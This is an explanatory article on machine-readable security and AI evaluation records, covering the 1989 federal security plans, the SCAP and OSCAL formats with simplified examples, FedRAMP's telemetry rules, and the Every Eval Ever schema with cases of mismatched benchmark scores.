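# Machine-readable safety evaluation records: better oversight or checkbox compliance?

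## What a machine-readable evaluation record is and why its value is disputed

A machine-readable evaluation record is a structured file containing what was tested, how, by whom, the results and the tester's conclusions, in a format that software can process without human help. Computer security specialists have exchanged the results of their checks this way for about two decades, and AI developers, evaluators and regulators are now starting to do so with AI safety evaluations. Supporters hope that shared files will let outsiders compare systems and catch problems early. Sceptics expect checkbox compliance, in which people meet the record's requirements without achieving the purpose behind them.

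The worry about checkbox compliance predates machine-readable records. The Computer Security Act of 1987 required US federal agencies to write a security plan for every computer system that held sensitive information and to send the plans to NIST, the US standards institute, and the National Security Agency for comment. In 1989 a joint team read what NIST counted as 1,583 plans from 63 civilian agencies and 27,992 from 441 Defense Department organizations. In its report, NIST IR 4409 (1990), the team concluded that it could not tell whether agencies had used the plans to plan their security or had produced "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP, the US programme that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, quoted that warning in January 2026 in RFC-0024, a proposal to move security plans from prose to structured data.

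The plans were paper forms with fields in which agencies marked each safeguard on a standard list as "in place", "planned", a mixture of the two, or "not applicable". NIST reported in the NCSL Bulletin's *Review of Federal Agency Computer Security and Privacy Plans (CSPP)* (1990) that most civilian plans followed the guidance and many safeguards seemed sensible for the systems concerned. But some respondents appeared to have just "checked the boxes", perhaps giving "a falsely optimistic picture". The plans rarely dealt with networks, contractors or links to other systems.

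The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed up on 22 of the plans. Agencies had marked 145 safeguards in these plans as not yet fully in place. GAO's *Computer Security* (1990) reports that, by the agencies' own account, 38% of these were in place a year later, although only 4% had a due date after that. Agencies had made all seven planned assignments of responsibility, but had finished only one of eleven planned risk assessments and none of the eleven planned design reviews and tests. Officials typically described the plans as "reporting requirements". They blamed tight budgets and weak support from senior management for the missing safeguards, and some managers had been given only days to write a plan.

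All of this happened without a data format, which is a problem for both sides of the present dispute. Box-ticking can't have originated with structured files, and it isn't obvious why they would cure it.

### The terms and the parties

An evaluation is an examination of a system to answer a question about it. Suppose a security standard requires passwords of at least 14 characters. This requirement is a control, a safeguard that the standard demands. A program reads the password setting on a server and gets the value 8. Reading the setting is a configuration check, and the value is an observation. An assessor concludes from the observation that the server fails the requirement, and this conclusion is the finding. The short password setting is also a vulnerability. FedRAMP (2026), which takes its definition from US law, counts misconfigurations, weak credentials and gaps in required controls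 as vulnerabilities, along with software flaws.

The record is the file that lists the server and setting checked, the tool used, the date, the value found and the conclusion. Two US standards supply formats for such files. SCAP covers automated vulnerability and configuration checks, and OSCAL covers controls, security plans and assessment results.

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator uses a program called a harness to give a language model a set of test questions and score its answers. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a shared format and public repository for evaluation results, gives the example of LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta. People have reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 for it on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses. A record that names the harness lets readers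 see why the scores don't match, when they might otherwise suspect an error or a lie.

Unlike the password case, the AI example has an observation but no control and no finding. Nobody has specified what MMLU score is enough for a given purpose, so someone still has to interpret the score of 63.7.

Four parties have a stake in a record: the developer or operator, who builds or runs the system; the assessor, who tests it; the overseer, often a regulator, whose job is to notice problems and act on them; and the customer, who must decide whether to buy or rely on the system. Anyone else who can notice a problem and act on it, such as an independent researcher, can also exercise oversight, and so can a customer, but the developer or operator cannot.

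Organizations often hold more than one of these roles. FedRAMP is both the final assessor and the overseer of a cloud service, and the provider usually hires the independent assessor who does the earlier work. An AI developer is often its own assessor. Batzner and colleagues include a field for whether the developer or an independent party ran the test, because incentives and trustworthiness can differ between them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework".

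### Readable, machine-generated and true

"Machine-readable" describes a record's format, not its quality. RFC-0024 borrows the definition in US law, under which a computer must be able to process the data easily "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Preserving the meaning requires more than recording the score. A score of 0.31 is good on a measure of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test, where higher is better. A file that leaves out the direction therefore loses the score's meaning, even though a computer can process it easily.

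FedRAMP defines "machine-generated" data as data produced automatically, "without the intervention or manipulation of a human during production". That definition alone would admit a lot of unreliable data, because a language model can write a confident description of a company's firewall rules with no human involved and without any data from the firewall. The proposal therefore adds a narrower term, deterministic telemetry, for verifiable data that comes directly from an authoritative source and amounts to a factual, reproducible observation of a system's state, configuration or behaviour. A note to the definition excludes generative AI output and other probabilistic inferences, which "do not constitute a factual record of the system state", and providers must not use them to produce telemetry.

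These definitions now appear word for word in the rules that FedRAMP launched in June 2026. FedScoop (2026) reported that the rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027. The definitions limit what a provider may call telemetry but don't require every provider to supply it. Most commenters on the proposal worried about complexity, and in its *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026), FedRAMP decided to strongly encourage telemetry, where feasible, for its two higher classes of service under the older certification route.

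A valid file can still contain a false record, because a person can type "in place" when nothing is in place. Direct readings are harder to fake, and someone else can repeat them, but they can still mislead. For example, a scanner may read four servers correctly while forty others go unscanned. GAO found a similar problem in the 1989 plans, where agencies had grouped many systems into one plan and reported a safeguard as in place for the whole group when only a few of the systems had it. Automatic collection from those few systems would have produced accurate data but left the same wrong impression about the group.

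FedRAMP wrote its rule for cloud services, and the rule does not fit AI evaluation neatly, because the system under test is often itself a generative model. A verbatim log of the model's output seems to qualify as an observation of its behaviour. But evaluators commonly have a second model read the log and score each answer as harmful or harmless, and those scores are the kind of probabilistic inference that the rule excludes. Even the log is only loosely reproducible. Batzner and colleagues note that the same model can give different results when different providers serve it. An AI evaluation record will therefore usually mix observation with inference, and readers need to be able to distinguish them.

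### The case for common formats

Much of the argument for machine-readable records is that they would reduce wasted work. Batzner and colleagues gathered results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks and found them in 31 formats, spread over leaderboards, papers, blog posts and log files. Researchers who want to study many results together can spend weeks cleaning the data first, and sometimes they have to pay to run the tests again. A common format removes most of that work. If the record also includes instance-level data, meaning the individual prompts, outputs and scores behind the total, other people can reanalyse it to answer questions that the original evaluator never considered. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

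The other attraction is speed, because AI systems change constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want "living assessments, not stale PDFs", in which each conclusion would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically once they no longer held. That requires data that software can read and compare with the system's current state. FedRAMP makes a related complaint about the security plans in use at the start of 2026, which it considers at best a minor improvement on a 1998 template. One person writes a narrative about each control, another reads it, and the text has no direct link to the system it describes.

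### The case against, and Goodhart's law

The strongest support for the sceptics comes from people who have done assessments for a living. Marks (2026), drawing on a career in technology risk, argues in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* that an organization can become very good at showing that it completed an assessment without showing that it assessed the right risk. Auditors want evidence and executives want something they can understand, so questions turn into checkboxes. The article responds to NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026), which sets out a method for building an assessment around an organization's own objectives. Marks approves of the draft's decision not to set a standard list of tests for every system to pass, but fears that compliance departments will turn the framework into such a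 list.

Two different things can go wrong here, and they call for different remedies.

One reason to doubt the value of these records is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop measuring well once it becomes a target. Students who understand a subject tend to do well in the exam, so marks are a fair guide to understanding. Once marks bring a reward, people look for the easiest way to raise them, which may have little to do with understanding. Marks then become a worse guide, even if every mark is honest. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for machine-readable governance of high-risk AI, gives the example of classifiers that developers tune to pass a statistical fairness test while the system goes on discriminating through proxies. The test result is real, so a record of it would be accurate despite the discrimination.

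The other is habit, which can take hold without rewards or bad faith. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on Diane Vaughan's work on the normalization of deviance, the process by which departures from good practice come to seem ordinary. Well-intentioned compliance regimes can become rituals in which people still follow the procedure but it gradually stops serving its purpose. The 1989 plans look more like this than like gaming, because a manager who has only a few days to return a form will just fill it in.

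Defenders of structured records have only partial replies. *AI Deployment Authorisation* would reject any score not backed by verifiable logs and artefacts, and would not let a good result on one dimension offset a bad result on another. This should stop invented scores, but it does much less about a genuine score on the wrong test. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* has a more modest aim, which seems more defensible: making non-compliance "observable and costly". It concedes that well-resourced organizations may still produce convincing but hollow paperwork.

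Brundage and colleagues expect rigid audit standards to decay into box-ticking, but they also expect loose standards to let companies shop around for a favourable opinion and auditors cut corners. They suggest fixing the goals and letting the practices change. The two camps are closer than they sound. Hardly anyone objects to a file that lists the model version and the test date. The camps disagree about how much of the assessor's judgement the choice of fields should settle in advance, and about what happens to the judgement that doesn't fit in any field.

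### Four tests of better oversight

Whether a record improves oversight is partly an empirical matter, and four questions make it easier to examine:

1. Does the record reveal problems sooner than people would otherwise have found them?
2. Does it change a decision?
3. Does it permit comparison between systems, or between one system and its earlier self?
4. Can an outsider check the claim?

Individual agencies learned little new from the 1989 plans, and about a third of the agencies GAO examined already had more thorough planning of their own. The plans were more informative in aggregate. The review team entered the status of every control from almost 1,600 civilian plans into a database, and NIST officials thought the controls most often marked "planned" showed where agencies needed more guidance.

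Some decisions did change, mostly on the overseers' side. NIST agreed to write guidance on security planning, which it published in 1998. Draft instructions from January 1990 called for NIST, the National Security Agency and the White House budget office to visit agencies and discuss their actual problems, a tacit admission that reading forms had not been enough. Computer security officers also told NCSL Bulletin that the exercise had made security easier to promote in their organizations, which is a real benefit but hard to measure.

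Comparison was possible but unreliable, because agencies disagreed about what "in place" meant. Two plans with the same entry could describe quite different situations, and counting entries would not have revealed the difference.

The plans did badly on the last question, partly because the budget office had kept them brief to avoid disclosing weaknesses to attackers. This gave the reviewers little to assess, and much of their feedback concerned whether a plan conformed to the official guidance. GAO found out what had become of the 145 safeguards by asking agency officials, and did not verify their answers.

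## How a security check becomes a data file

GAO had to rely on officials' answers, but SCAP lets a program test a safeguard directly if software can read that safeguard.

The requirement that passwords have at least 14 characters is one of the simplest examples. It starts as a sentence in a hardening guide, which tells administrators how to make a product harder to attack. Quinn, Scarfone and colleagues (2010) explain in *Guide to Adopting and Using the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* that NIST's public collection of these guides began as English prose. Administrators followed the instructions through a system's menus, checked the setting and recorded any problems by hand. SCAP splits the requirement into a checklist rule, a test and a product name, which a scanner combines when it examines a computer.

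### The checklist rule

Authors write the rule in XCCDF, the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format. SCAP 1.4, which NIST published in June 2026, still uses the version that NIST's *Specification for the Extensible Configuration Checklist Description Format (XCCDF) Version 1.2* set out in 2011. Simplified, the rule looks like this:

```xml
<Value id="min-length" operator="greater than or equal">
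  <value>8</value>
  <value selector="high">14</value>
</Value>

<Profile id="internet-server">
  <refine-value idref="min-length" selector="high"/>
</Profile>

<Rule id="password-length" severity="medium">
  <rationale>Short passwords are easier to guess.</rationale>
  <platform idref="cpe:2.3:o:microsoft:windows_server_2022:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*"/>
  <check system="OVAL">
    <check-export value-id="min-length" export-name="var-1"/>
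    <check-content-ref href="oval.xml" name="def-1"/>
  </check>
</Rule>
```

The number is kept separate from the rule so that one checklist can serve several kinds of system. A profile is a named set of choices, and the stricter profile here replaces the default of 8 with 14. Both numbers come from a sample in the specification, which also sets a minimum of 12 for that profile. An organization could therefore lower the 14 to 12, but no further.

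The threshold is the first human choice that the file leaves unexplained. Somebody chose 14, presumably after weighing the risk of guessing against the annoyance to users, but the file records only the number. XCCDF's optional rationale field is meant to explain why the rule matters, and a rationale such as "Short passwords are easier to guess" would justify 10 or 20 equally well.

NIST's examples set this number differently. Federal agencies rate systems as low, moderate or high impact, based on the harm a breach could do. Quinn and colleagues' example requires 8 characters on a moderate-impact Windows XP machine and 12 on a high-impact one, while the XCCDF specification suggests 12 for moderate impact. A moderate-impact machine set to 10 would pass under Quinn and colleagues' example and fail under the specification's. NIST meant these as examples, not advice, but a checklist doesn't show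 whether a threshold was carefully argued or arbitrary.

Small details of wording matter too. NIST's sample uses the operator "equals", which, taken literally, would fail a server that demands 16 characters.

The author also rates the rule's severity, here "medium", before seeing any of the computers it will apply to. A profile can change that rating, or keep the rule in the report but leave it out of the score.

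### The product name

The long string in the platform line follows the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), a standard for naming hardware, operating systems and applications. The "o" stands for operating system, the next two parts name the vendor and product, and each asterisk matches any value for a detail such as version or language.

CPE names partly determine which computers the rule applies to. To check whether a product is present, the scanner looks up its CPE name in a dictionary that points to a test for that product. If the computer doesn't match the platform line, the scanner reports the rule as not applicable. This is correct for a Linux machine. But if the author forgot to list another version of Windows, the scanner will report the same thing for computers running that version, and the result doesn't show whether the author left it out by mistake or on purpose.

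### The machine test

The rule contains no instructions for finding the password setting. It points to a definition in OVAL, the Open Vulnerability and Assessment Language, which describes what to read from a computer and what to compare it with:

```xml
<definition id="def-1" class="compliance">
  <criterion test_ref="test-1"/>
</definition>

<passwordpolicy_test id="test-1">
  <object object_ref="windows-password-policy"/>
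  <state state_ref="long-enough"/>
</passwordpolicy_test>

<passwordpolicy_state id="long-enough">
  <min_passwd_len operation="greater than or equal" var_ref="var-1"/>
</passwordpolicy_state>
```

The object is the thing to read, the state is the condition it must meet, and the variable receives the value 14 from the checklist.

The guide was about passwords, but the test's author chose to check a policy setting instead. Windows applies the setting when people choose new passwords, so a server can pass while some accounts still have short passwords from before the setting changed. The choice is reasonable because Windows doesn't store passwords in a form that a scanner could measure, but a reader of the result has to know about it.

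Some rules have no reliable automated test. For these, a checklist can point to a questionnaire in OCIL, the Open Checklist Interactive Language. A person answers the questions, perhaps after following step-by-step directions to inspect the system by hand. The answer is then recorded as "pass" or "fail", just like the result of an automated test, although the record shows which checking system it came from.

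### The scan

The checklist, tests and product names are packaged in a bundle, which must contain everything the scanner needs. Lubell (2019), in *SCAP Composer*, compares each part to a snapshot, because the bundle holds a time-stamped copy of a file that may keep changing elsewhere. If the guide's minimum later rises to 16, existing bundles will still test for 14.

Whoever runs the scan chooses a profile, and the choice can be wide. OpenSCAP, an open-source scanner, lists eleven profiles in a 2016 checklist for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7, including one for the payment card industry. With the internet-server profile, the password check then runs as follows:

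1. The scanner confirms that the computer runs the product named in the rule.
2. It takes the value 14 from the profile and passes it to the OVAL test.
3. The test reads the server's minimum password length and gets 8.
4. It compares 8 with 14 and returns "false".
5. The scanner translates "false" into "fail" and writes the result.

The translation in the last step depends on the type of test. *The Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Waltermire, Quinn and colleagues, 2011) gives the conversion table. "True" becomes "pass" for a compliance test, because the system has the required setting, but "fail" for a vulnerability test, because the system has the flaw.

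The XCCDF result, again simplified, looks like this:

```xml
<TestResult end-time="2026-11-30T09:14:00Z">
  <profile idref="internet-server"/>
  <target>server12.example.gov</target>
  <set-value idref="min-length">14</set-value>
  <rule-result idref="password-length" severity="medium">
    <result>fail</result>
    <check system="OVAL">
      <check-content-ref href="#oval-report" name="def-1"/>
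    </check>
  </rule-result>
  <score>67.5</score>
</TestResult>
```

SCAP also requires the scanner's name and the account that it used. The data file includes the threshold, but the rule's rationale and wording remain only in the checklist. The 8 is also missing unless the checklist's author told the scanner to import it. The specification acknowledges that a result "only has meaning relative to the Rules that produced it" and urges toolmakers to preserve the connection, but it doesn't specify how. It does require at least one overall score.

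### What each result means

XCCDF allows nine values for the result of a rule. The middle column of the table gives how the specification defines each one, and the right-hand column applies that definition to the password rule.

| Result | What it asserts | Password example |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The target met every condition of the rule. | The server requires 14 characters. |
| fail | The target did not meet every condition. | The server requires 8. |
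| error | The checking engine could not finish, so compliance is uncertain. | The scanner's account lacked permission to read the policy. |
| unknown | The testing tool hit a problem and cannot tell the result. | The tool could not interpret the engine's output. |
| notapplicable | The rule does not apply to this target. | The rule is for a different version of Windows. |
| notchecked | The engine did not evaluate the rule. | The rule has no test, or one the scanner does not support. |
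| notselected | The checklist, as used, did not include the rule. | The chosen profile switches the rule off. |
| informational | The engine ran the check, but only to gather information. | The output lists the password length for an auditor to read. |
| fixed | The target failed, and then a person or tool repaired it. | The length was 8 and a tool changed it to 14. |

This is an advance on the 1989 forms, which had no way to record that a check had not been carried out. Only "pass", "fail" and "fixed" show whether the system met the requirement, so anyone who treats "error", "unknown" and "notchecked" results as passes, or drops them from a total, is adding a judgement that is not in the scanner's output.

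The results "notapplicable" and "notselected" are easy to confuse. The first should mean that a rule doesn't apply to the computer, whereas the second means that somebody chose to leave the rule out. The result file may not record that choice, because it must list every rule that the profile selected but can omit the others.

This matters most for exceptions. Suppose an agency can't use 14-character passwords on an old server and relies on a physical security token instead. Quinn and colleagues accept that an organization may drop a check when it has a compensating control, meaning another safeguard that does the same job. The agency can switch the rule off in its tailoring file and doesn't have to add a remark explaining why.

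An auditor who changes a result after the scan has to record more. XCCDF's override records the old result, the new one, the time, who authorized the change and why. In the specification's example, a scanner fails a Windows registry setting because its access restrictions are tighter than the test's author expected. A human inspects the setting, changes "fail" to "pass" and explains the reason. So the format can preserve a judgement that somebody makes openly. But it requires less of an organization that makes the exception before the scan, so a busy agency has good reason to do it then.

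### The collected report

A central office that gathers results from thousands of computers needs to know which computer each one came from and which tests produced it. SCAP packs this information into ARF, the Asset Reporting Format:

```xml
<asset-report-collection>
  <report-request>the checklist and tests used</report-request>
  <asset>server12.example.gov</asset>
  <report id="xccdf-report">password-length: fail</report>
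  <report id="oval-report">def-1: false; length found: 8</report>
  <relationship>both reports are about server12</relationship>
</asset-report-collection>
```

With a full report like this one, a reader can trace the "fail" back to the 8, the 14 and the stated rationale. But a report can contain much less and still comply with the standard. *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for version 1.4. A scanner "should" include the checklist and tests in its report but doesn't have to. If it includes them, it must also include any tailoring file it used.

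The observed value is also optional. Waltermire and colleagues required scanners to offer full OVAL results with the data collected from the system, full results without those data, and "thin" results containing little more than each test's identifier and outcome. Whoever sets up the scanner chooses among the three, probably with storage in mind. In a thin report, a server with a minimum of 13 looks the same as a server with no minimum.

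### The same journey for a software flaw

A known software flaw starts with a CVE entry instead of a sentence in a guide. When someone announces a new flaw, it receives a CVE identifier, and NVD traditionally adds a severity score and the CPE names of the affected products. An entry for an imaginary mail program might look like this in simplified form:

```json
{
  "id": "CVE-YYYY-NNNNN",
  "description": "A crafted message lets an attacker run code.",
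  "affected": "cpe:2.3:a:acme:mail:*:*:*:*:*:*:*:*",
  "versionEndExcluding": "4.2.7"
}
```

The last line means that every version before 4.2.7 has the flaw. An author turns this into an OVAL test with two conditions:

```xml
<definition id="def-2" class="vulnerability">
  <criteria operator="AND">
    <criterion comment="Acme Mail is installed"/>
    <criterion comment="its version is lower than 4.2.7"/>
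  </criteria>
</definition>
```

If the scanner finds version 4.2.5, both conditions hold, the test returns "true" and the checklist result is "fail". Someone chose the boundary at 4.2.7, much like the 14. A developer or analyst worked out which releases contained the faulty code, and may have checked old versions thoroughly or just assumed they were all affected.

A match shows that the computer has a version on the affected list, but it doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw there. Linux distributors often repair a flaw in an older release without adopting the developer's new version number, so a program labelled 4.2.5 may already contain the fix. The faulty code may also belong to a feature that the administrator has turned off, or a firewall may block the network connection the attack needs.

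CVE-2008-4250, the Windows flaw that the Conficker worm used to spread, is a real example. The worm attacked through the service that Windows uses to share files over a network, so an unpatched computer had the flaw but couldn't be attacked that way if a firewall blocked this traffic. Quinn and colleagues suggest combining a test for the flaw with a second OVAL test, which looks for a registry entry that some variants of Conficker left behind. A match on the second test is evidence of infection. Neither test shows whether an uninfected computer could be attacked successfully. Finding that out would require trying the attack or tracing a path to the faulty code.

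A "pass" raises the opposite problem. Waltermire and colleagues specify that when a result carries a CVE identifier, "pass" has to mean that the system is unaffected by the flaw. But the scanner has checked only that the installed version isn't on the list of affected versions, which isn't enough to establish this. The list may be incomplete, or an administrator may have installed the new version without restarting the program, leaving the old code running in memory.

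Waltermire and colleagues state that judging a checklist's security value is outside SCAP's scope, and they recommend that organizations try checklists out on test systems.

### Observation, risk and finding in OSCAL

OSCAL covers more of the assessment process than SCAP does. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025) divides OSCAL into three layers: controls, how a system implements them, and how they are assessed. Results belong to the assessment layer, and people can write them in XML, JSON or YAML and convert between these formats without losing information.

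NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layer* describes the results model, which keeps apart three things that a SCAP result tends to merge: observations, risks and findings. Each observation comes with its evidence. A risk describes a weakness and what might follow from it. A finding rests on observations and risks, and can include whether the system meets the aim of a control. In simplified YAML, the password result becomes:

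```yaml
reviewed-controls: [IA-5]
subjects: [server12]
observations:
  - id: obs-1
    description: Minimum password length is 8.
    evidence: scan of 30 November 2026
risks:
  - id: risk-1
    statement: An attacker could guess a short password.
    status: open
findings:
  - control: IA-5
    state: not-satisfied
    observations: [obs-1]
    risks: [risk-1]
```

IA-5, in NIST's catalogue of security controls, covers the management of passwords and other means of logging in. It includes much more than password length. Under IA-5, Quinn and colleagues' sample checklist also tests whether the system stops people from reusing old passwords, and they note that a checklist may check a control only partially. A server could therefore pass the length rule and still fail IA-5, and someone has to decide how much evidence is enough. SCAP can group rules under a control and calculate a score for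 the group. OSCAL records the assessor's conclusion separately and links it to the supporting evidence.

The separation is most useful when people disagree. Suppose a scanner reports the vulnerable mail program, and the assessor discovers that the Linux distributor has already fixed it. The observation that version 4.2.5 is installed remains true, but the assessor can record the result as a false positive. If the server does have the flaw but is on an isolated network, the assessor can adjust the risk without changing the observation. An agency that has to keep the program running regardless can record the risk as operationally required. A SCAP override can also include the reason a "fail" became a "pass", but it changes only one result, so the assessor has to explain all these distinctions in prose.

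OSCAL also records more of an assessment's scope. A SCAP result covers one computer and one checklist. An OSCAL results file lists the controls the assessor reviewed and the parts of the system that were in scope. It must also link to an assessment plan, which links to the system's security plan, so a reader can compare the planned assessment with the work done. The file can also include the assessor's formal assertions, a log of the work and a date on which the results should expire.

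The two formats can work together, with a SCAP scan serving as evidence for an OSCAL observation. The threshold of 14 would still have no justification in the file, because the results model doesn't require an assessor to defend a threshold set elsewhere. The structure also can't ensure that anyone thinks about the results. A tool could turn every failed rule into an observation, copy the rule's severity into the risk and mark the control "not satisfied", all without an assessor looking at the server. The file would then have three separate entries, but the only judgement in it would be the one the checklist's author made before the scan.

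## How an AI evaluation becomes a data file

A scanner that checks a password setting reads a number that already exists. An AI evaluator first has to produce something to measure, usually by putting questions to a model, and the score depends on how the evaluator does this. A typical run has five steps:

1. The harness turns each question into a prompt, often adding an instruction and a few worked examples.
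2. It sends the prompt to the model, which may run on a company's servers or on the evaluator's own hardware.
3. The model answers under settings such as temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, and a limit on the length of the answer.
4. The harness picks the answer out of the model's output and scores it.
5. The harness averages the scores.

People can make different choices at every step and still report the result under the same name. This is how LLaMA 65B got its two MMLU scores, 63.7 and 48.8. In 2023, users of a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed that the model scored far lower there than in Meta's paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how staff ran the same multiple-choice questions through three programs: the original code by the test's creators, Stanford's HELM, and the LM Evaluation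 Harness from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the leaderboard used. The scoring rules differed more than the prompts, which varied only slightly, for example in whether the word "Choices" came before the options.

| Program | When the model gets the point | LLaMA 65B | Falcon 40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | The right letter is the most probable of A, B, C and D. | 63.6 | 55.8 |
| HELM | The model writes the right letter. | 63.7 | 57.1 |
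| LM Evaluation Harness, January 2023 | The right letter and the full text of its answer are together the most probable of the four options. | 48.8 | 52.7 |

Under MMLU's original scoring rule, a model can get the point even if it would have written something else, such as "Zygote". The choice of program also changed the ranking. Falcon 40B beat LLaMA 65B on the LM Evaluation Harness but lost on the other two programs. Contributors then rewrote the harness's MMLU test to match the original, so a record of this score needs to include the harness's version as well as its name.

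Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) compares developers' MMLU scores with Stanford's results from standardized prompts. It makes every raw prompt and prediction public, so readers can check the answers behind any of Stanford's scores.

### What the harness saves

Most harnesses keep a log, but each has its own layout. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts the task, settings, scores and individual answers into one log. HELM spreads them over up to five files. The LM Evaluation Harness writes a summary and saves the individual answers only if the user asks for them. Batzner and colleagues wrote converters that turn all three kinds of log into their shared format, Every Eval Ever.

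Conversion sometimes involves guesswork. If an answer in an LM Evaluation Harness log has no numeric score, the converter enters zero and marks the answer wrong, whereas a SCAP scanner that could not determine a result would report "unknown".

### The shared record

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, reproduce a real Every Eval Ever record. The software company Writer had tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Here is a simplified version, with descriptions in place of two optional parts:

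```json
{
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-04-18",
  "source_metadata": {
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party",
    "source_organization_name": "Writer, Inc."
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "wasp", "version": "0.3.0"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking",
    "served_model": "sglang/moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "GPQA Diamond",
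    "source_data": {"hf_repo": "reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond"},
    "metric_config": {
      "lower_is_better": false,
      "metric_name": "Accuracy"
    },
    "score_details": {"score": 0.843},
    "generation_config": "temperature, length limit, prompt template"
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": "link to the individual answers"
}
```

The schema has five blocks. The source block identifies the organization behind the result and its relationship to the developer. It also records whether the result came directly from an evaluation run or was copied from a paper or leaderboard, because a copied result can include only what the original publication disclosed.

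The model block identifies the model and records whether the evaluator ran it through a hosting service or with a local program (here SGLang). The generation settings include temperature and the length limit. For an agent, a model that takes actions with software tools, they can also include the available tools and limits on the run.

The results block contains the score and the information needed to interpret it, such as the metric, its range, whether higher or lower is better, and any estimate of statistical error. If a second model graded the answers, the record can name that model and include its instructions. These fields help readers separate observation from inference, provided the evaluator fills them in.

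Instance-level data go into a companion file with one line per question. Each line has the prompt, output and score, and can also include the reference answer, the method of extracting the model's answer and any tool calls. Writer's score of 0.843 corresponds to 167 correct answers out of 198. The summary doesn't show which 31 questions the model got wrong, or whether those errors came from misunderstanding the questions or running out of space.

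According to the summary, Writer took its questions from a copy of the dataset, not from the location listed in the benchmark's description, so a careful reader would check that the two versions match. The schema requires the record's creation date, but the date of the test itself is optional.

### Blanks and contradictions

Every record must include an identifier, a creation date, the schema version, a source, a harness, a model and at least one result. Most other information is optional, and "unknown" is an acceptable entry. For example, a HELM record for OpenAI's GPT-4o lists both the harness version and the hosting service as "unknown".

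Batzner and colleagues chose a lenient standard because a strict one would have excluded most existing results. They estimate that rerunning the roughly 230,000 results in the repository would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one, not counting the extra cost of agents. Reuel and colleagues say that evaluators have historically not adopted documentation that they must fill in by hand.

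However, an evaluator loses nothing by leaving a field blank. Batzner hopes that visibility will be enough, saying in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* that "once the community sets a new standard, reporting practices shift". The format launched in February 2026, so it's too early to tell whether this will happen.

The repository also keeps results that contradict each other. Each run gets its own random identifier, and nobody can edit an accepted record. A contributor who finds a mistake adds a corrected record, and the old one stays, with a link to its replacement. Maintainers can mark a record as retracted or disputed, but they don't decide which of two valid runs is right. If an agent's developers complain that a leaderboard used an outdated harness, the maintainers keep the leaderboard's result, flag the dispute and invite the developers to submit another result.

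Both MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B therefore remain, each with its harness. A database that kept one score per model and test would have lost one of them, along with the evidence that the scoring rule mattered. But whoever analyses the data has to decide which records are duplicates.

### What comparison exposed

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, shows why the name of a metric may not be enough. Lower perplexity is better, and developers often use it to check how much damage they did by compressing a model. To calculate it, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors over a text, divides by the text's length and takes the exponential:

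perplexity = exp(total error / length)

The length can be a number of words or of tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. Batzner and colleagues report results for two models on the same text:

| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |

The total error for each model is the same in both columns. Someone who measured Llama-2-7B per token before compressing it and per word afterwards might blame the compression for a 3.3-point rise in perplexity that came only from the change of unit. No fixed conversion factor would solve this, because models split text differently. Based on these figures, Llama-2-7B appears to have used about 1.28 tokens per word and OPT-6.7B about 1.05. OPT's perplexity is therefore twice Llama's per token but only 1.4 times as high per word.

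Instance-level data allow a more demanding check. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM tests on three older models, compared the new scores with Stanford's official ones question by question, and found several kinds of mismatch.

The worst case was in a test that asks whether two product listings describe the same item. The official and new runs each had 1,000 questions with the same 1,000 identification numbers, but they had no questions in common. A newer version of pandas, a common data-handling library, had reordered the rows before HELM took its sample. Matching the runs by number would have compared answers to different questions. The shared format instead gives each question a hash, a code calculated from its content, and comparing the hashes revealed the error.

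The official record of one reasoning test showed a score of zero for the model Pythia-6.9B, with every answer empty. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so HELM cut every answer down to nothing before scoring it. In the new run, which used different software to serve the model, Pythia-6.9B got some answers right. The shared record showed the empty answers, but the researchers had to check HELM's own files and code to find the cause.

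Scores on a test of factual knowledge agreed only about 92% of the time, but this doesn't necessarily indicate an error. The test used a high temperature, so chance affected the answers. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². For example, if the model gets a question right 10% of the time, two runs will agree on it 82% of the time. The recorded official settings also called for five answers per question, but the official file contained only one.

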